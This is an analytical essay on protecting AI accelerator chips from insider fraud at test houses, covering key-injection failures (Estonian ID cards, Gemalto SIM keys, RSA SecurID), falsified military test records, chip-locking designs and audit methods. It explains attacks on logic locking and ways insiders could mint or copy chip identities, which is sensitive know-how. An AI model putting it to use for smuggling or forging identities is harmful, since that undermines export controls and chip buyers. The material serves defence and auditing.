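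The insider's keys also have to match the smuggler's chips. The 10,080 keys in the earlier example cover about a tenth of the run, so a smuggler who bought 1,000 chips at random would have keys for only about 100 of them. Drop shipment could improve the match, because the test house might send a whole lot to one customer. A complete record of the run would be far more valuable, since the smuggler could look up the key for any chip. Key servers and their backups therefore need stronger protection than any single tester.

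Insider fraud will probably become more attractive as identity checks spread and false paperwork stops being enough. Designers that generate device keys on the chip will face much less risk from copying, but they will still have to guard against minted identities and stolen chips. The danger for accelerators already in use is harder to judge. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a security expert's view that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed for location tracking, which would let a firmware update make old chips trackable. If someone recorded those keys during testing, the update would rely on compromised identities, and it couldn't replace a key written in fuses.

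## Recorded failures at sites that load keys and test chips

Companies were loading secret keys into identity cards, SIM cards and login tokens long before AI accelerators had identities, and some of their failures have become public. American courts have also punished makers of military electronics for skipping tests and falsifying the results. None of these companies was an outside test house working on accelerators, so each case applies only partly to such test houses.

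### Keys made outside the chip in Estonia

Estonians use a national identity card to sign documents, log in to public services and vote online. The chip in each card holds private keys, which do the same job as an accelerator's device key. Estonia's contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required the chip to generate these keys itself and never release them.

Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, showed that the manufacturer had sometimes broken this rule. Parsovs collected certificates from the public repository and found several cases in which different people's cards contained the same private key, so the cardholders could impersonate each other. Two chips that generate their own random keys will practically never produce the same one, so something outside the cards must have generated the key and loaded it twice.

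Parsovs reported the problem to Estonia's Information System Authority in February 2017. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, the agency did not accept his report without checking it, and confirming the finding took well over a year. The agency asked an Estonian company, Cybernetica, to examine the public keys statistically, because programs that generate RSA keys (an older type than most new chips use) leave recognisable patterns in them. Cybernetica and university researchers concluded that 74,581 cards had keys generated outside the chip. About 12,500 of those cards were still in use when the authorities announced the fault in May 2018, and their holders had two weeks to replace them.

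The authorities knew of no misuse, and Gemalto denied the violation. In September 2018 the Estonian police sued for a contractual penalty of €152 million, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. That is about €2,000 for each affected card.

The keys in question came from outside Gemalto's factory. ID.ee's official notice *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* traces the faulty cards to renewals at police service points, where staff used the manufacturer's application. The police ran the service points, but Gemalto had set up the system, and the police later found that nobody at their agency knew where the system made the keys. A chip designer that puts its own testers in a test house could also be unaware of where keys are made if another company writes the software.

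Arne Ansper of Cybernetica suspected that the motive was to save time. A card can take minutes to generate an RSA key because it has to search for two large prime numbers. An elliptic-curve key, like the one in a Caliptra chip, needs little more than a random number and a short calculation, so a test house has less reason to take this shortcut with accelerators. It might still be tempted if the random number generator on a new chip failed often and delayed production.

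The Estonian case is good evidence for searching a registry for repeated public keys, but only a few of the cards shared a key. Cybernetica found the rest through patterns in RSA keys. Elliptic-curve public keys normally contain no such patterns, so if a test house made a different elliptic-curve key outside each chip, neither method would be likely to reveal it. Parsovs also depended on Estonia publishing its certificates. Chip designers usually keep their registries private, so outside researchers can't check them this way.

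Auditors missed the practice for all five years it lasted, Harrik reported in an article on Parsovs's doctoral thesis for the Estonian science site Novaator. Margus Arm of the Information System Authority responded that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements, so it can't find a fault in the requirements. This doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the contract already required the chip to generate its own keys. The auditors presumably checked the documented process and not the keys it produced.

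Parsovs found a second flaw, in which the manufacturing process put damaged RSA public keys into certificates. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. For example, 53 × 61 = 3,233, but if a fault changes the product to 3,234, it factors into 2 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 11. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and a similar fault can turn a number that nobody can factor into one with many small factors. Anyone who factors the damaged number can compute a private key that works with the certificate. In one Estonian case, the damage led to full recovery of the private key.

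A damaged elliptic-curve key is less dangerous, since it will almost always fail a simple mathematical check. But the cause could easily recur on a test floor, where the public key also passes through several machines before anyone signs it. The remedy, described earlier, is for the tester to check the finished certificate against the key in the chip.

### SIM keys on their way to phone companies

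Gemalto was the world's leading maker of SIM cards. Each SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company needs a copy to recognise the card and encrypt its traffic, so the factory has to send each phone company a file of keys along with the cards. Anyone who reads that file can copy the cards' identities.

In February 2015 the news site The Intercept reported that the British and American intelligence agencies GCHQ and the NSA had attacked Gemalto in 2010 and 2011 to get these keys. DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015) attributes the underlying documents to Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor. Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) published its own findings and agreed that such an operation had probably taken place.

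Gemalto had noticed parts of the attack at the time. In June 2010 its staff saw someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. In July they discovered that an attacker was sending a phone company fake Gemalto emails with an attachment that could install malicious software. Other attempts targeted the computers of employees in regular contact with customers. Gemalto didn't know who was responsible until the documents appeared.

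Gemalto maintained that the attackers reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys in bulk. It read the documents to mean that the agencies intercepted keys on their way from suppliers to phone companies. Gemalto had made encrypted transfer its standard practice before 2010, but some other suppliers and phone companies had chosen not to use it. According to the documents, interception failed against Pakistani networks, which received their keys from Gemalto through the encrypted system. The documents also mention the theft of 300,000 keys from a Somali phone company that Gemalto had never supplied.

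These details support Gemalto's account of how the agencies worked. Its claim that nobody got further into its systems is weaker, because it relies on five-year-old records from the company's own monitoring tools, which Gemalto reviewed in less than a week. Gemalto also conceded that intelligence agencies have far greater resources than ordinary hackers, and it had a strong commercial reason to reassure its customers.

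For accelerators, the case is most relevant when someone has to transport a file of secrets, such as injected device keys or unlock tokens for returned chips.

The attackers' choice of targets also applies to test houses. Someone who wants a test house's data may find it easier to attack the engineers who email lot results to the designer than the isolated network on the test floor. An attacker could also get in through the designer's office, where staff expect attachments from the test house.

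### The theft of SecurID data

A SecurID token is a small device that shows a new login code at short intervals. It calculates each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's server has a copy of the seed, so it can calculate the same code and compare the two. RSA, which makes the tokens, therefore has to handle seeds that someone else could use to imitate the tokens.

In March 2011 RSA disclosed that attackers had taken information about SecurID from its systems. Its security staff had detected the attack while it was in progress. Art Coviello, the company's executive chairman, wrote to customers that the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on them but might be used to weaken their protection in a broader attack. RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* urged customers to act immediately.

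Neither document identifies what the attackers took. Stolen seeds would fit Coviello's description, because a thief who could calculate a token's codes would normally still need to know whose token it was and that person's PIN. But RSA did not confirm in its letter that seeds were stolen, so only the theft of SecurID data is certain.

On June 2, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. It then offered replacement tokens to certain customers, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Coviello's first letter had said such an attack was possible, but customers who were reassured by other parts of it relied for more than two months on tokens that RSA later offered to replace. A designer whose test house reports a break-in should probably treat any secrets stored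 there as stolen until the investigation is over.

RSA detected the attack early but still had to replace tokens. A break-in at a server that injects device keys would be far harder to fix. RSA could mail customers new tokens, but replacing a fused key means replacing an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Falsified tests of military circuits

The best-documented cases of false test records come from American makers of hybrids, which are sealed packages containing several small chips and circuits. The armed forces required tests to show that each package could survive heat, cold and shock.

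Natel Engineering, a Californian company, made hybrids for fighter jets and missiles. In June 1993 it pleaded guilty to two counts of fraud for falsifying quality checks and agreed to pay $2.2 million in fines (Los Angeles Times, *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 1993). The case began when Glenn Woodbury, a former testing supervisor at Natel, wrote to defence officials, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The investigation took more than five years.

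Hughes, a much larger company, made hybrids for the radar systems of several fighters. Aldred and Goodearl reported the company to the government in 1986. Largely on their evidence, a federal jury convicted it of criminal conspiracy in 1992, and it received a $3.5 million fine. According to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, the jury found that Hughes had knowingly produced circuits without the tests its contracts required, and had sold the military some circuits that had failed their tests, without correcting the defects.

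*Hughes Microelectronics*, a teaching case on the same events, describes the conflict between testing chips thoroughly and delivering them on time. Test houses for AI chips are under similar pressure now that customers are reserving capacity more than a year ahead. An employee who is behind schedule might skip the check that a chip's fuses are locked and record a pass. A spokesman for another circuit maker told the Los Angeles Times that an untested circuit could work one moment and fail the next. A chip with unlocked fuses can likewise seem sound to its buyer.

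Other cases are less conclusive. SpaceNews reported that Northrop Grumman paid $12.5 million to settle allegations that one of its divisions had not tested certain electronic parts for extreme temperatures, but a settlement is not a finding of guilt. In 1984, after NASA had blamed a Texas Instruments chip for delaying a space shuttle launch, the Pentagon stopped deliveries of military equipment containing suspect chips from the company. Time reported that officials believed improper testing might have let substandard circuits reach as many as 80 contractors. The Pentagon acted on a suspicion, and a designer who lost confidence in a test house's enrollment records might likewise have to hold back sound chips.

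These companies were testing their own products, whereas a test house tests products for other companies. The Natel and Hughes cases are still strong evidence that people will falsify test records for ordinary commercial reasons and that proving the falsification can take years.

The Natel and Hughes cases are weaker evidence about theft, because both companies passed off untested or defective circuits as good, whereas a thief would record good chips as bad. A customer who receives a bad part may eventually complain, but the thief's false records would not give any customer a reason to do so.

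In both convictions, the crucial evidence came from people who had seen the work. Such evidence may be less likely for a theft by two people on a night shift. Skipping tests to meet a delivery date usually requires the cooperation of supervisors and many ordinary employees, any of whom may object, whereas a small theft needs fewer people, all of whom profit from keeping quiet.

### Thefts from test houses and forged accelerator identities

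None of these cases involves employees stealing chips, rejects or test programs from a packaging or test firm. None involves an AI accelerator, so they include no confirmed case of a forged accelerator identity from a test house. Either could still have happened. Court records would be the best place to look for thefts, and a proper search would have to cover Chinese-language judgments as well as English ones because so much testing takes place in Taiwan and mainland China.

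Even a thorough search could miss many failures, because companies and governments often keep them quiet. Harrik describes another flaw in Estonia's identity cards, which affected the chip in every card issued in 2011. The authorities discovered it in 2012 and decided to withhold the details, which Parsovs still could not get nine years later. Arm defended the general policy of fixing a problem before announcing it, since an early announcement can help criminals, but agreed that the state could be more open.

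Commercial disputes can stay private too. ERR News' *Gemalto* reports that when the Estonian police went to court, Gemalto complained that it had been negotiating a settlement in "extreme" confidentiality. A chip designer and a test house would have even more reason to settle quietly, because the designer would not want customers to doubt its chips and the test house would not want to lose its other clients. If the loss were small, the test house might simply dismiss the employee responsible.

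A forged accelerator identity would be particularly easy to miss. A researcher found the Estonian duplicates by comparing hundreds of thousands of published certificates, and the SIM operation became public because a former contractor leaked secret documents. Few people outside Nvidia or its competitors can make such a comparison for accelerators. Smugglers have so far managed with false paperwork, so a clean record would be weak evidence of what insiders will do once an export licence or a location check depends on the key.

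## Chip designs that limit what the test house can do

In the Natel and Hughes cases, customers learned of the false test records largely because employees spoke up. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to design chips that don't depend on the honesty of the people who test them. Some don't work until the designer unlocks them, so thieves have little reason to steal them. Others exchange encrypted messages with the designer through the tester, which makes it harder to forge or copy a chip's identity.

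### Locking a chip's logic

Logic locking adds gates to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with a secret key. In the simplest version, described in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026), the designer places XOR and XNOR gates on randomly chosen internal wires. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. Each wrong key bit therefore inverts the signal on one wire.

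Remote activation, or active metering, was an early use of locking. Each chip produces a unique number, usually from a PUF. The test house sends this number to the designer, who returns a key that unlocks only that chip. Because each chip needs its own key, the designer can count the unlocked chips.

Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) point out in *CSST* that the test house has to unlock these chips before it can test them. In the earlier hypothetical lot, the designer would issue 1,029 keys for final test. If an insider reported 61 failures instead of 51, ten unlocked, working chips would be left over, the same number as without the lock.

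### Secure split test

*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) proposes keeping the chip locked during testing. The chip also scrambles its test results, so only the designer can tell whether it passed.

In the original version, the tester reads a random number from each die, sends it to the designer and waits for a test key before it runs the test. If each exchange took one second, the hypothetical lot would need an extra 25 minutes at wafer sort and 17 at final test. Testing would also stop if the connection to the designer failed.

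The 2014 version removes this wait:

1. Each die generates a random number and stores it permanently. It outputs a copy encrypted with the designer's public key, which the tester can't read. The number controls both the lock and the scrambling.
2. The tester runs its patterns on the whole wafer. It sends the designer each die's identifier, its encrypted number and a short summary of its scrambled outputs.
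3. The designer decrypts each number, calculates the summary that a good die would produce with it, and passes the dies that match.
4. After packaging, the designer sends a new random number that changes the scrambling. The test house therefore can't resend the wafer-sort results instead of testing again.
5. The test house sends the new summaries for all the chips together.
6. The designer returns an unlock key for each chip that passed, and the tester stores it permanently in the chip.

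The unlock key cancels the difference between two parts of a chip's random number. Suppose the parts are 1011 and 0110. Each locking gate receives one bit from each part and inverts its signal if the two bits differ. The designer sends the key 1101, which the chip XORs with 0110 to get 1011. The two parts now match, so every gate passes its signal unchanged. The same key won't unlock a chip with a different random number.

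Split test would make the theft in the invented lot nearly pointless. An insider could still send false results for ten good chips, but the designer would then withhold their keys, and the stolen accelerators wouldn't compute without them.

Rahman and colleagues calculate that the extra circuits would add between about 0.02 and 1.6 percent to the area of a chip with ten million gates, depending mainly on how thoroughly the chip scrambles its results and where the scrambling circuit sits. In simulations of two standard test circuits, about half of the scrambled bits differed from the true results. Half is ideal because an attacker could easily correct results in which nearly all the bits were wrong.

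Accelerators would be harder to test this way. A single summary shows that a die failed but not which core is dead, so a designer who sells chips with a few dead cores would need a summary for each core. Engineers at the test house would also find it harder to tell a bad chip from a worn socket. The biggest problem is system-level test, which runs real software and so needs an unlocked chip. After unlocking, an insider could again report a working chip as a failure, although the designer would at least have a list of every chip it had unlocked.

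Rahman and colleagues conclude that their method prevents chip piracy completely, but simulations cannot establish that. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a later design that combines split test with a new locking circuit and also protects companies that license circuit blocks to chip designers.

### Testing before activation

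Plaza and Markov (2014) proposed a chip lock that leaves test responses unchanged, so an untrusted test house can test the chip before the designer activates it. *FORTIS* (2016), by Guin, Shi and colleagues, also places testing before activation but adds an encrypted exchange for the unlock key.

*COMA* (Azar, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019) explains how FORTIS works. During testing, the tester can load any values into the registers that will later hold the unlock key, so it can find broken gates without knowing the key. The chip then generates a random message and signs it with a private key. It encrypts the message and signature with a second random number, and encrypts that number with the designer's public key.

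The designer decrypts everything and checks the signature. It then encrypts the unlock key with the chip's second random number and sends it back. The tester passes the encrypted key to the chip but can't decrypt it.

Azar and colleagues list six weaknesses in FORTIS. The most serious for chip identities is that every chip has the same private key, so the designer can't tell one chip from another. An attacker can write software that imitates a chip and requests an unlock key from the designer. The private key might leak through the chip's power use, and an attacker might force the second random number to a known value. FORTIS needs secure memory for the unlock key, and it doesn't specify a source of truly random starting values.

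Their own design, COMA, keeps the unlock key off the main chip. A trusted chip in the same package, or a remote server, sends the key each time the main chip needs activating. Before each activation, the trusted side picks a random number that determines how it will reorder and invert the key's bits. It sends this number and then the rearranged key, both encrypted. The main chip reverses the rearrangement. A recording of one activation is useless for the next because the random number will be different.

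Temporary activation could solve split test's problem with system-level test. The designer could activate an accelerator for the test, and it would lock itself again when the power went off. Azar and colleagues report that COMA takes 14 percent less area than earlier systems for managing activation keys.

The remote version needs a connection to the server at every activation, which an isolated data centre doesn't have. Remote activation would also let the designer disable a customer's accelerators by refusing to activate them, which some buyers would object to. The version with a trusted chip needs no outside connection, but someone has to make that chip and put it into the package. A thief who took the whole package would also have the chip that unlocks it.

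### Attacks on logic locking

The usual attacker in this research has the locked circuit design, which the foundry can supply, and an unlocked chip to experiment on. Anyone can buy an unlocked chip once the product is on sale.

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and the designer puts an XOR locking gate on each input. Of the four possible keys, 00 is correct. The attacker puts 1 on both inputs of the unlocked chip and gets 1. In the locked design, only the key 00 gives this output, so one experiment eliminates the other three keys. For a real circuit, a program called a SAT solver looks for inputs that give different outputs under the remaining keys. The attacker tries those inputs on the unlocked chip, eliminates the keys that don't match the result, and repeats this until all the remaining keys give the same output for every input.

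Researchers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key spoils the output for only one input pattern. Each experiment then eliminates very few keys, and the attack can take far too long. But these locks barely stop a thief from using the chip. If the locked circuit has 64 input bits, a wrong key gives the wrong output for only one of about 18 quintillion patterns. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) describes AppSAT, an attack that stops as soon as it finds a key that is nearly always right. Other attacks find the key by analysing the structure of the circuit, without an unlocked chip.

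Ordinary test tools can also help an attacker. An abstract in the CPS-VO research archive describes an attack that uses commercial software for generating test patterns. The attack needs at most one pattern per key bit, or 128 for a 128-bit key, and its inventors believe it can break any locked circuit.

A dishonest test house may not need any of these attacks. The NIST paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) notes that whoever loads the locking keys into the chips already has them. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that even a mathematically strong lock gives little protection if an attacker can observe the key in storage or during loading.

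Much of the research avoids this problem by assuming that the designer loads the key. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), for example, the foundry delivers the locked chip to the designer, who stores the key in it. This arrangement doesn't suit a company whose test house ships chips directly to customers. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), a survey of protection methods, lists logic locking as a defence against test facilities, but locking protects against a facility only if the facility never sees the key.

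### Delivering secrets to a new die

POCA and PROTECTS are meant to get secrets, including locking keys, into a chip without revealing them to the test house.

The protocol in *POCA* (Sami, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) starts at wafer sort, when the die first receives power. The designer first authenticates the die through the tester. The designer and the die then establish a shared secret key, which the designer uses to encrypt the chip's other secrets. The die decrypts and stores them. The team implemented the protocol for both custom and programmable chips and reports that it resists every attack they know of.

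Authentication is the difficult step because the designer can probably recognise a new die only by something the foundry built into it, as in OpenTitan's exchange. *The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities* (2021) examined existing methods of loading secrets at untrusted test sites and found that authentication and logic locking were inadequate protection. The paper raised particular concern about foundries that collude with test sites.

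*PROTECTS* (2023) treats both the foundry and the test house as untrustworthy. In a trial on a chip design with an open-source processor, its method added 0.36 percent to the area and 0.54 percent to the power use. These figures suggest that overhead isn't the main obstacle to using it. But as with other injected secrets, someone with access to the designer's server could still copy the chips.

### Intel's fuse attestation

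A chip with debugging switched on is a bad place for a real device key, because an engineer may be able to read the key out. Gotze, Li and Iovino (2014), in *Fuse Attestation to Secure the Provisioning of Secret Keys*, describe a way for a key server to check a chip's configuration fuses before it sends a key:

1. The tester powers up the chip and writes its configuration fuses. These determine, among other things, whether the chip is a production part or a debug part.
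2. The chip derives a key from its PUF.
3. The chip encrypts its identifier and its PUF key with a global key, which is built into the metal layers and may be the same on every chip of the design. It sends the result to the server along with an unencrypted copy of the identifier.
4. The chip encrypts its configuration fuses and identifier with the PUF key and sends them too.
5. The server decrypts both messages. It checks that the identifiers match and that the fuses follow the rules for a production part.
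6. The server encrypts a device key and the chip's identifier with the PUF key and sends them back through the tester.
7. The chip decrypts the message, checks the identifier and writes the device key into its fuses.

The tester never handles the device key in readable form. A message meant for another chip fails the check in step 7. However, the patent also allows a version that skips this check and writes the encrypted value directly into the fuses.

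The procedure proves how the chip was configured before it received a key, but not which key ended up in the fuses. If the tester cut the power during step 7, the server would still have a record of a key that the chip didn't store correctly. A designer could easily add a final step in which the server sends a random number and the chip returns a MAC computed with its new key. A chip with a wrong or damaged key would return the wrong MAC.

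The published steps also don't include a random number from the server. If someone could still write configuration fuses after step 4, the tester could resend the chip's old report and get a production key for a chip whose debug access was now open. Locking those fuses first would prevent this.

The global key is a bigger weakness. Anyone who knows it can program a laptop to invent a PUF key, claim to be a production chip and receive a genuine device key. An administrator who had recorded the messages could also copy device keys, by using the global key to recover each chip's PUF key and the PUF key to decrypt the device key. A leak of the global key could therefore expose every chip whose messages someone had saved.

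Intel owns the patent, which Gotze and colleagues obtained in November 2014. A patent doesn't show that Intel used the method in its products.

### A security enclave from 2025

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CITADEL, which combines several of these ideas in a small security processor that a designer can add to a larger chip. One threat the paper considers is a test house that reads a new chip's identifier during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit.

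In CITADEL, several circuit blocks each contain a PUF. The security processor XORs their outputs and hashes the result to get a 256-bit identifier. An HSM on the test floor supplies an encryption key, which the chip uses to send the identifier to the designer's online database. The database rejects any identifier it already contains. If it accepts the identifier, the chip registers its other secrets, including its locking keys, and the HSM moves the chip to the next life-cycle state.

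Raj and colleagues assume that attackers might destroy the HSM but can't corrupt its actions or messages, and they compare it to a cash machine. They also require the chip to be physically inside the HSM during registration, which would prevent someone from connecting a laptop by cable in place of the chip. This requirement would be awkward to meet at wafer sort, where the dies are still joined under a prober. At final test, it would probably need a special socket and extra handling.

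The HSM's administrators also remain a risk. The HSM generates the key that each chip uses to communicate for the rest of its working life, so anyone who extracted these keys could impersonate the chips. The online database also holds chip identifiers and cryptographic keys and would be an even more attractive target.

CITADEL added between 10.5 and 17.5 percent to the area of three small test designs, and similar amounts to their power use. But the security processor itself takes about 0.76 square millimetres in an old 45-nanometre process, which would be less than 0.1 percent of the area of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. A newer process would shrink it further. The connections to each protected block take extra space, from 0.7 percent of a large encryption block to 5.9 percent of a small input-output block.

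Raj and colleagues' comparison with other systems is less reliable. It lists OpenTitan as having no life-cycle management, although OpenTitan's documentation describes a life-cycle controller in detail.

### Packages with several dies

An accelerator package contains several dies, and a dishonest packaging company could replace one of them. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) describes a package that authenticates its dies at start-up by comparing hashes with stored values. However, the packaging company must return the finished package to the designer's side for testing and loading the secrets. The design therefore avoids the untrusted test house rather than making it safe to use one, and companies that outsource testing would have to take that work back.

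*InterPUF* (2026) authenticates dies by combining PUFs with multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. It also points out that designers have to consider more companies as chips move from a single die to several dies from different suppliers. A designer who enrolls only the main processor can't tell from that processor's identity whether the rest of the package is genuine.

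### What key generation on the chip leaves open

Generating the device key on the chip removes the easiest ways to copy an identity, since neither the test house nor the designer has a file of device keys to steal. It doesn't stop minting, because a laptop can supply an equally plausible public key. A PUF doesn't stop minting either. Its output is unique to the chip, but the designer first receives that output through the tester, and an altered test program could send a different value.

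The designer therefore needs to recognise a genuine chip by something the designer knew before enrollment. This is the shared private key in FORTIS, the global key in Intel's patent, and the MAC key in OpenTitan and Caliptra. All of these keys probably pass through the foundry, so the designs are all vulnerable to the collusion described earlier.

*Secure provisioning in an untrusted environment* (Case, Covey and colleagues, 2015), a patent assigned to Freescale Semiconductor, describes a chip that computes a signing key from secret values embedded by one organisation and a "trust anchor" embedded by another. Someone who learned only one of these couldn't compute the key. If every chip had the same secret values and trust anchor, though, someone who learned both could imitate any chip in the product line.

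Checking each chip after delivery, before endorsing it, seems more dependable where the designer or the buyer can do it, because the test house no longer controls the connection between the chip and the verifier.

### How the designs compare

Few of these designs are publicly known to have been used in industry. A study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), found that nobody had yet defined a formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across the whole supply chain. American government agencies have paid for much of the research, partly through a DARPA programme whose list of threats inspired the one in CITADEL.

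Encrypted delivery of keys is closest to ordinary practice. Rambus sells a ready-made circuit block for it and says that contract manufacturers currently load keys unencrypted on their test equipment. Rambus has a commercial interest in this claim, and the Intel and Caliptra procedures show that some companies already handle keys more securely.

| Design | Main harm it prevents | Who could still defeat it | Evidence of industrial use |
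|---|---|---|---|
| Secure split test | Unrecorded chips, until the designer unlocks them | Staff who run tests on unlocked chips | Simulations only |
| *FORTIS* | Unrecorded chips | Anyone who obtains the shared private key | A similar framework received a patent in 2023, according to *Comprehensive framework for protecting intellectual property in the semiconductor industry* (2023) |
| COMA | Unrecorded chips, even after testing | Whoever controls the trusted chip or activation server | Research design |
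| *POCA* and *PROTECTS* | Copying through the tester | Key-server staff, and probably the foundry | Research prototypes |
| Intel's fuse attestation | Production keys in debug chips, and copying through the tester | Anyone who obtains the global key | A patent |
| CITADEL | Counterfeit registrations | Administrators of the HSM and database | Research design |
| Key generation on the chip | Copying | For minting, a foundry engineer working with a tester administrator | Published procedures from Intel, OpenTitan and Caliptra |

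Of these designs, generating keys on the chip would probably help an accelerator designer most, because it is well documented and doesn't require changing how the test house finds faults. Locking would add protection against theft, but the designer would have to choose a lock that makes a stolen chip useless and keep the lock's key from the test house. Even then, an attacker with the circuit design and a working chip might break the lock.

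## Auditing a test house

The designer depends on the test house to report rejects truthfully and to enroll only real chips, however well the chip protects its key. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) lists falsified test results as a threat, along with hidden circuits and replaced components. Auditors can detect some of this if they examine the chips, keys and scrap themselves. Estonia's auditors missed five years of improper key generation, apparently because they checked the documented process instead.

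### Preparing the audit

A designer's own auditors have the best data, including the registry and the approved test program, but they can enter only where the contract allows. A certifier sees the site's procedures but usually has no registry to compare them with. Government inspectors may have the legal power to enter, but only in their own country, and they must get the registry from the designer.

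The contract should give the designer a right of inspection before the first wafer arrives. ASIC North, a chip-design firm, reserves this right for itself and its customers, and requires test reports and test data to be kept for at least ten years. A designer who buys testing through a foundry needs the foundry to pass on the same right.

Before the visit, the auditors should request:

- a list of every building, subcontractor and scrap dealer that handles the chips
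- the names of everyone who can edit test programs or administer testers
- an inventory of every HSM that contains the signing key, including backups
- the original tester files for several lots, which the auditors choose at random
- the records of engineering samples, manual corrections and chips that failed a retest after passing.

Comparing the test house's records with the designer's copies shows auditors where to look. Some visits should be at night and unannounced, because a site that expects auditors can hide problems before they arrive.

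### Signatures, programs and scrap

Many HSMs can log or count the signatures they make. Auditors read the count at the start and end of a period and compare the increase with the number of chips shipped. Suppose the count rises by 1,003 while the test house ships 978 chips, a difference of 25. According to the records, 18 of the extra signatures came from chips that were tested twice, and 5 from chips that failed after enrolling. The remaining two signatures have no matching chip, and each could be a minted identity.

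The auditors should count distinct public keys as well as signatures, since a Caliptra chip can have two certificates. They also need the signature count from every HSM on the inventory, because an administrator could restore a backup of the key to a spare HSM and sign certificates there without changing the first HSM's count.

Even when the number of enrolled keys matches the number of chips, someone could have enrolled a key generated on a laptop in place of a chip's key. Auditors can detect this only by sending the chip a challenge and checking its response against the enrolled key.

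To check the test program, the auditors can pick a tester once they are on the floor, stop it, remove its disk and hash the files on their own computer. They should not rely on the hash the tester reports, because its administrator can make it report the approved value. Hashing the files separately bypasses the tester's operating system, although it could miss code that exists only in memory. Stopping the tester also interrupts the lot being tested, so the contract should settle who pays for the lost time.

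The designer can also test how the site treats good chips. Another site tests some packaged chips without writing their identity fuses, and the designer records their barcodes and mixes them into ordinary lots. If the test house logs one as a reject, either the two sites' testers disagree or someone may be diverting good chips. Detecting a low rate of theft takes many planted chips. If an insider steals 1 percent of good chips, 20 planted chips have only an 18 percent chance of including a stolen one. With 300, spread over many lots, the chance is about 95 percent.

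UTAC's Singapore test plant shows how auditors can expect a well-run site to handle scrap. Staff put rejected packages in sealed plastic bags and move them in a locked, caged trolley to a reject control centre. They also account for the "skeletons", the remains of wafers after a machine has picked out the good dies. UTAC's list of protected assets includes the key to the centre's compactor.

The auditors should choose several bags, compare the seals with the log, count and scan the contents, and power up a sample. They should then watch the scrap until the compactor or shredder has destroyed it. UTAC also lets customers take their scrap back. Taking it back seems worthwhile for accelerators, as long as the designer counts the packages on arrival.

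Engineering samples need a similar check. UTAC requires chips removed for quality checks to either return to the stage they came from or go to secure storage and destruction. An auditor can pick ten samples from the log and ask to see them within the hour.

### Retesting chips elsewhere

The test house should first commit to a final shipping list. The auditors then select chips from the list using random numbers that the test house can't predict, and send the chips in sealed packaging to another company's site. If the test house ships directly to customers, the auditors have to take the sample before the chips leave or borrow chips from the buyers.

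At the second site, a technician mounts each chip on a server board and does four things:

1. Reads the device identifier and finds its entry in the registry.
2. Sends the chip a random number and checks the signed reply against the public key in the registry.
3. Reads the life-cycle state and confirms that the fuses are locked.
4. Runs an accelerator's normal calculations at full speed.

A full electrical retest would also need a second set of load boards and a copy of the test program, neither of which the four identity checks need. Sharing the test program would give one more company access to it.

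The size of the sample determines how rare a problem the auditors can find. A chip is false if it has no valid key of its own or doesn't match its records. If a fraction p of the chips is false, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1 percent are false, the chance that a sample of 3,000 misses them all is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the auditors have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

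This assumes that the test recognises every false chip. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to about 78 percent, and the auditors need to test roughly 6,000 chips to bring it back to 95 percent. A genuine chip whose key an insider has copied still passes all four checks, so even testing the whole run would not reveal the copy.

The test can also flag true chips as false. If it does this to one true chip in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false alarms, as many as the false chips the auditors expect to find. The auditors therefore need a slower second examination before they accuse anyone.

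A sample without any false chips suggests that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, but a run of 100,000 could still contain almost 100 false chips. If there were only ten, the sample would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one. The auditors also have to draw the sample from the whole run. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a lot of 978 chips would contain about one false chip, and they would have to test 930 of the 978 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

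Sampling is therefore best at finding widespread problems, such as a test program that leaves fuses unlocked. It can't find unrecorded chips, because they aren't on the shipping list.

### Searching for duplicate keys in deployed chips

A copied key usually has only one registry entry, so auditors have to look for copies among chips in use. The designer could send every data centre a different random number and ask it to have all its accelerators sign it within the same hour. If two data centres return signatures from the same key, a second machine either has a copy of the key or is relaying requests to the real chip, because an honest owner could hardly move an accelerator between data centres that quickly.

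The search fails if the owner keeps one of the two machines offline. Owners may also object to revealing how many accelerators they run and where. Sending hashes of the public keys wouldn't hide much from the designer, who can hash every key in the registry and look for matches. An independent body could compare the keys and report only the duplicates, though owners would have to trust that body.

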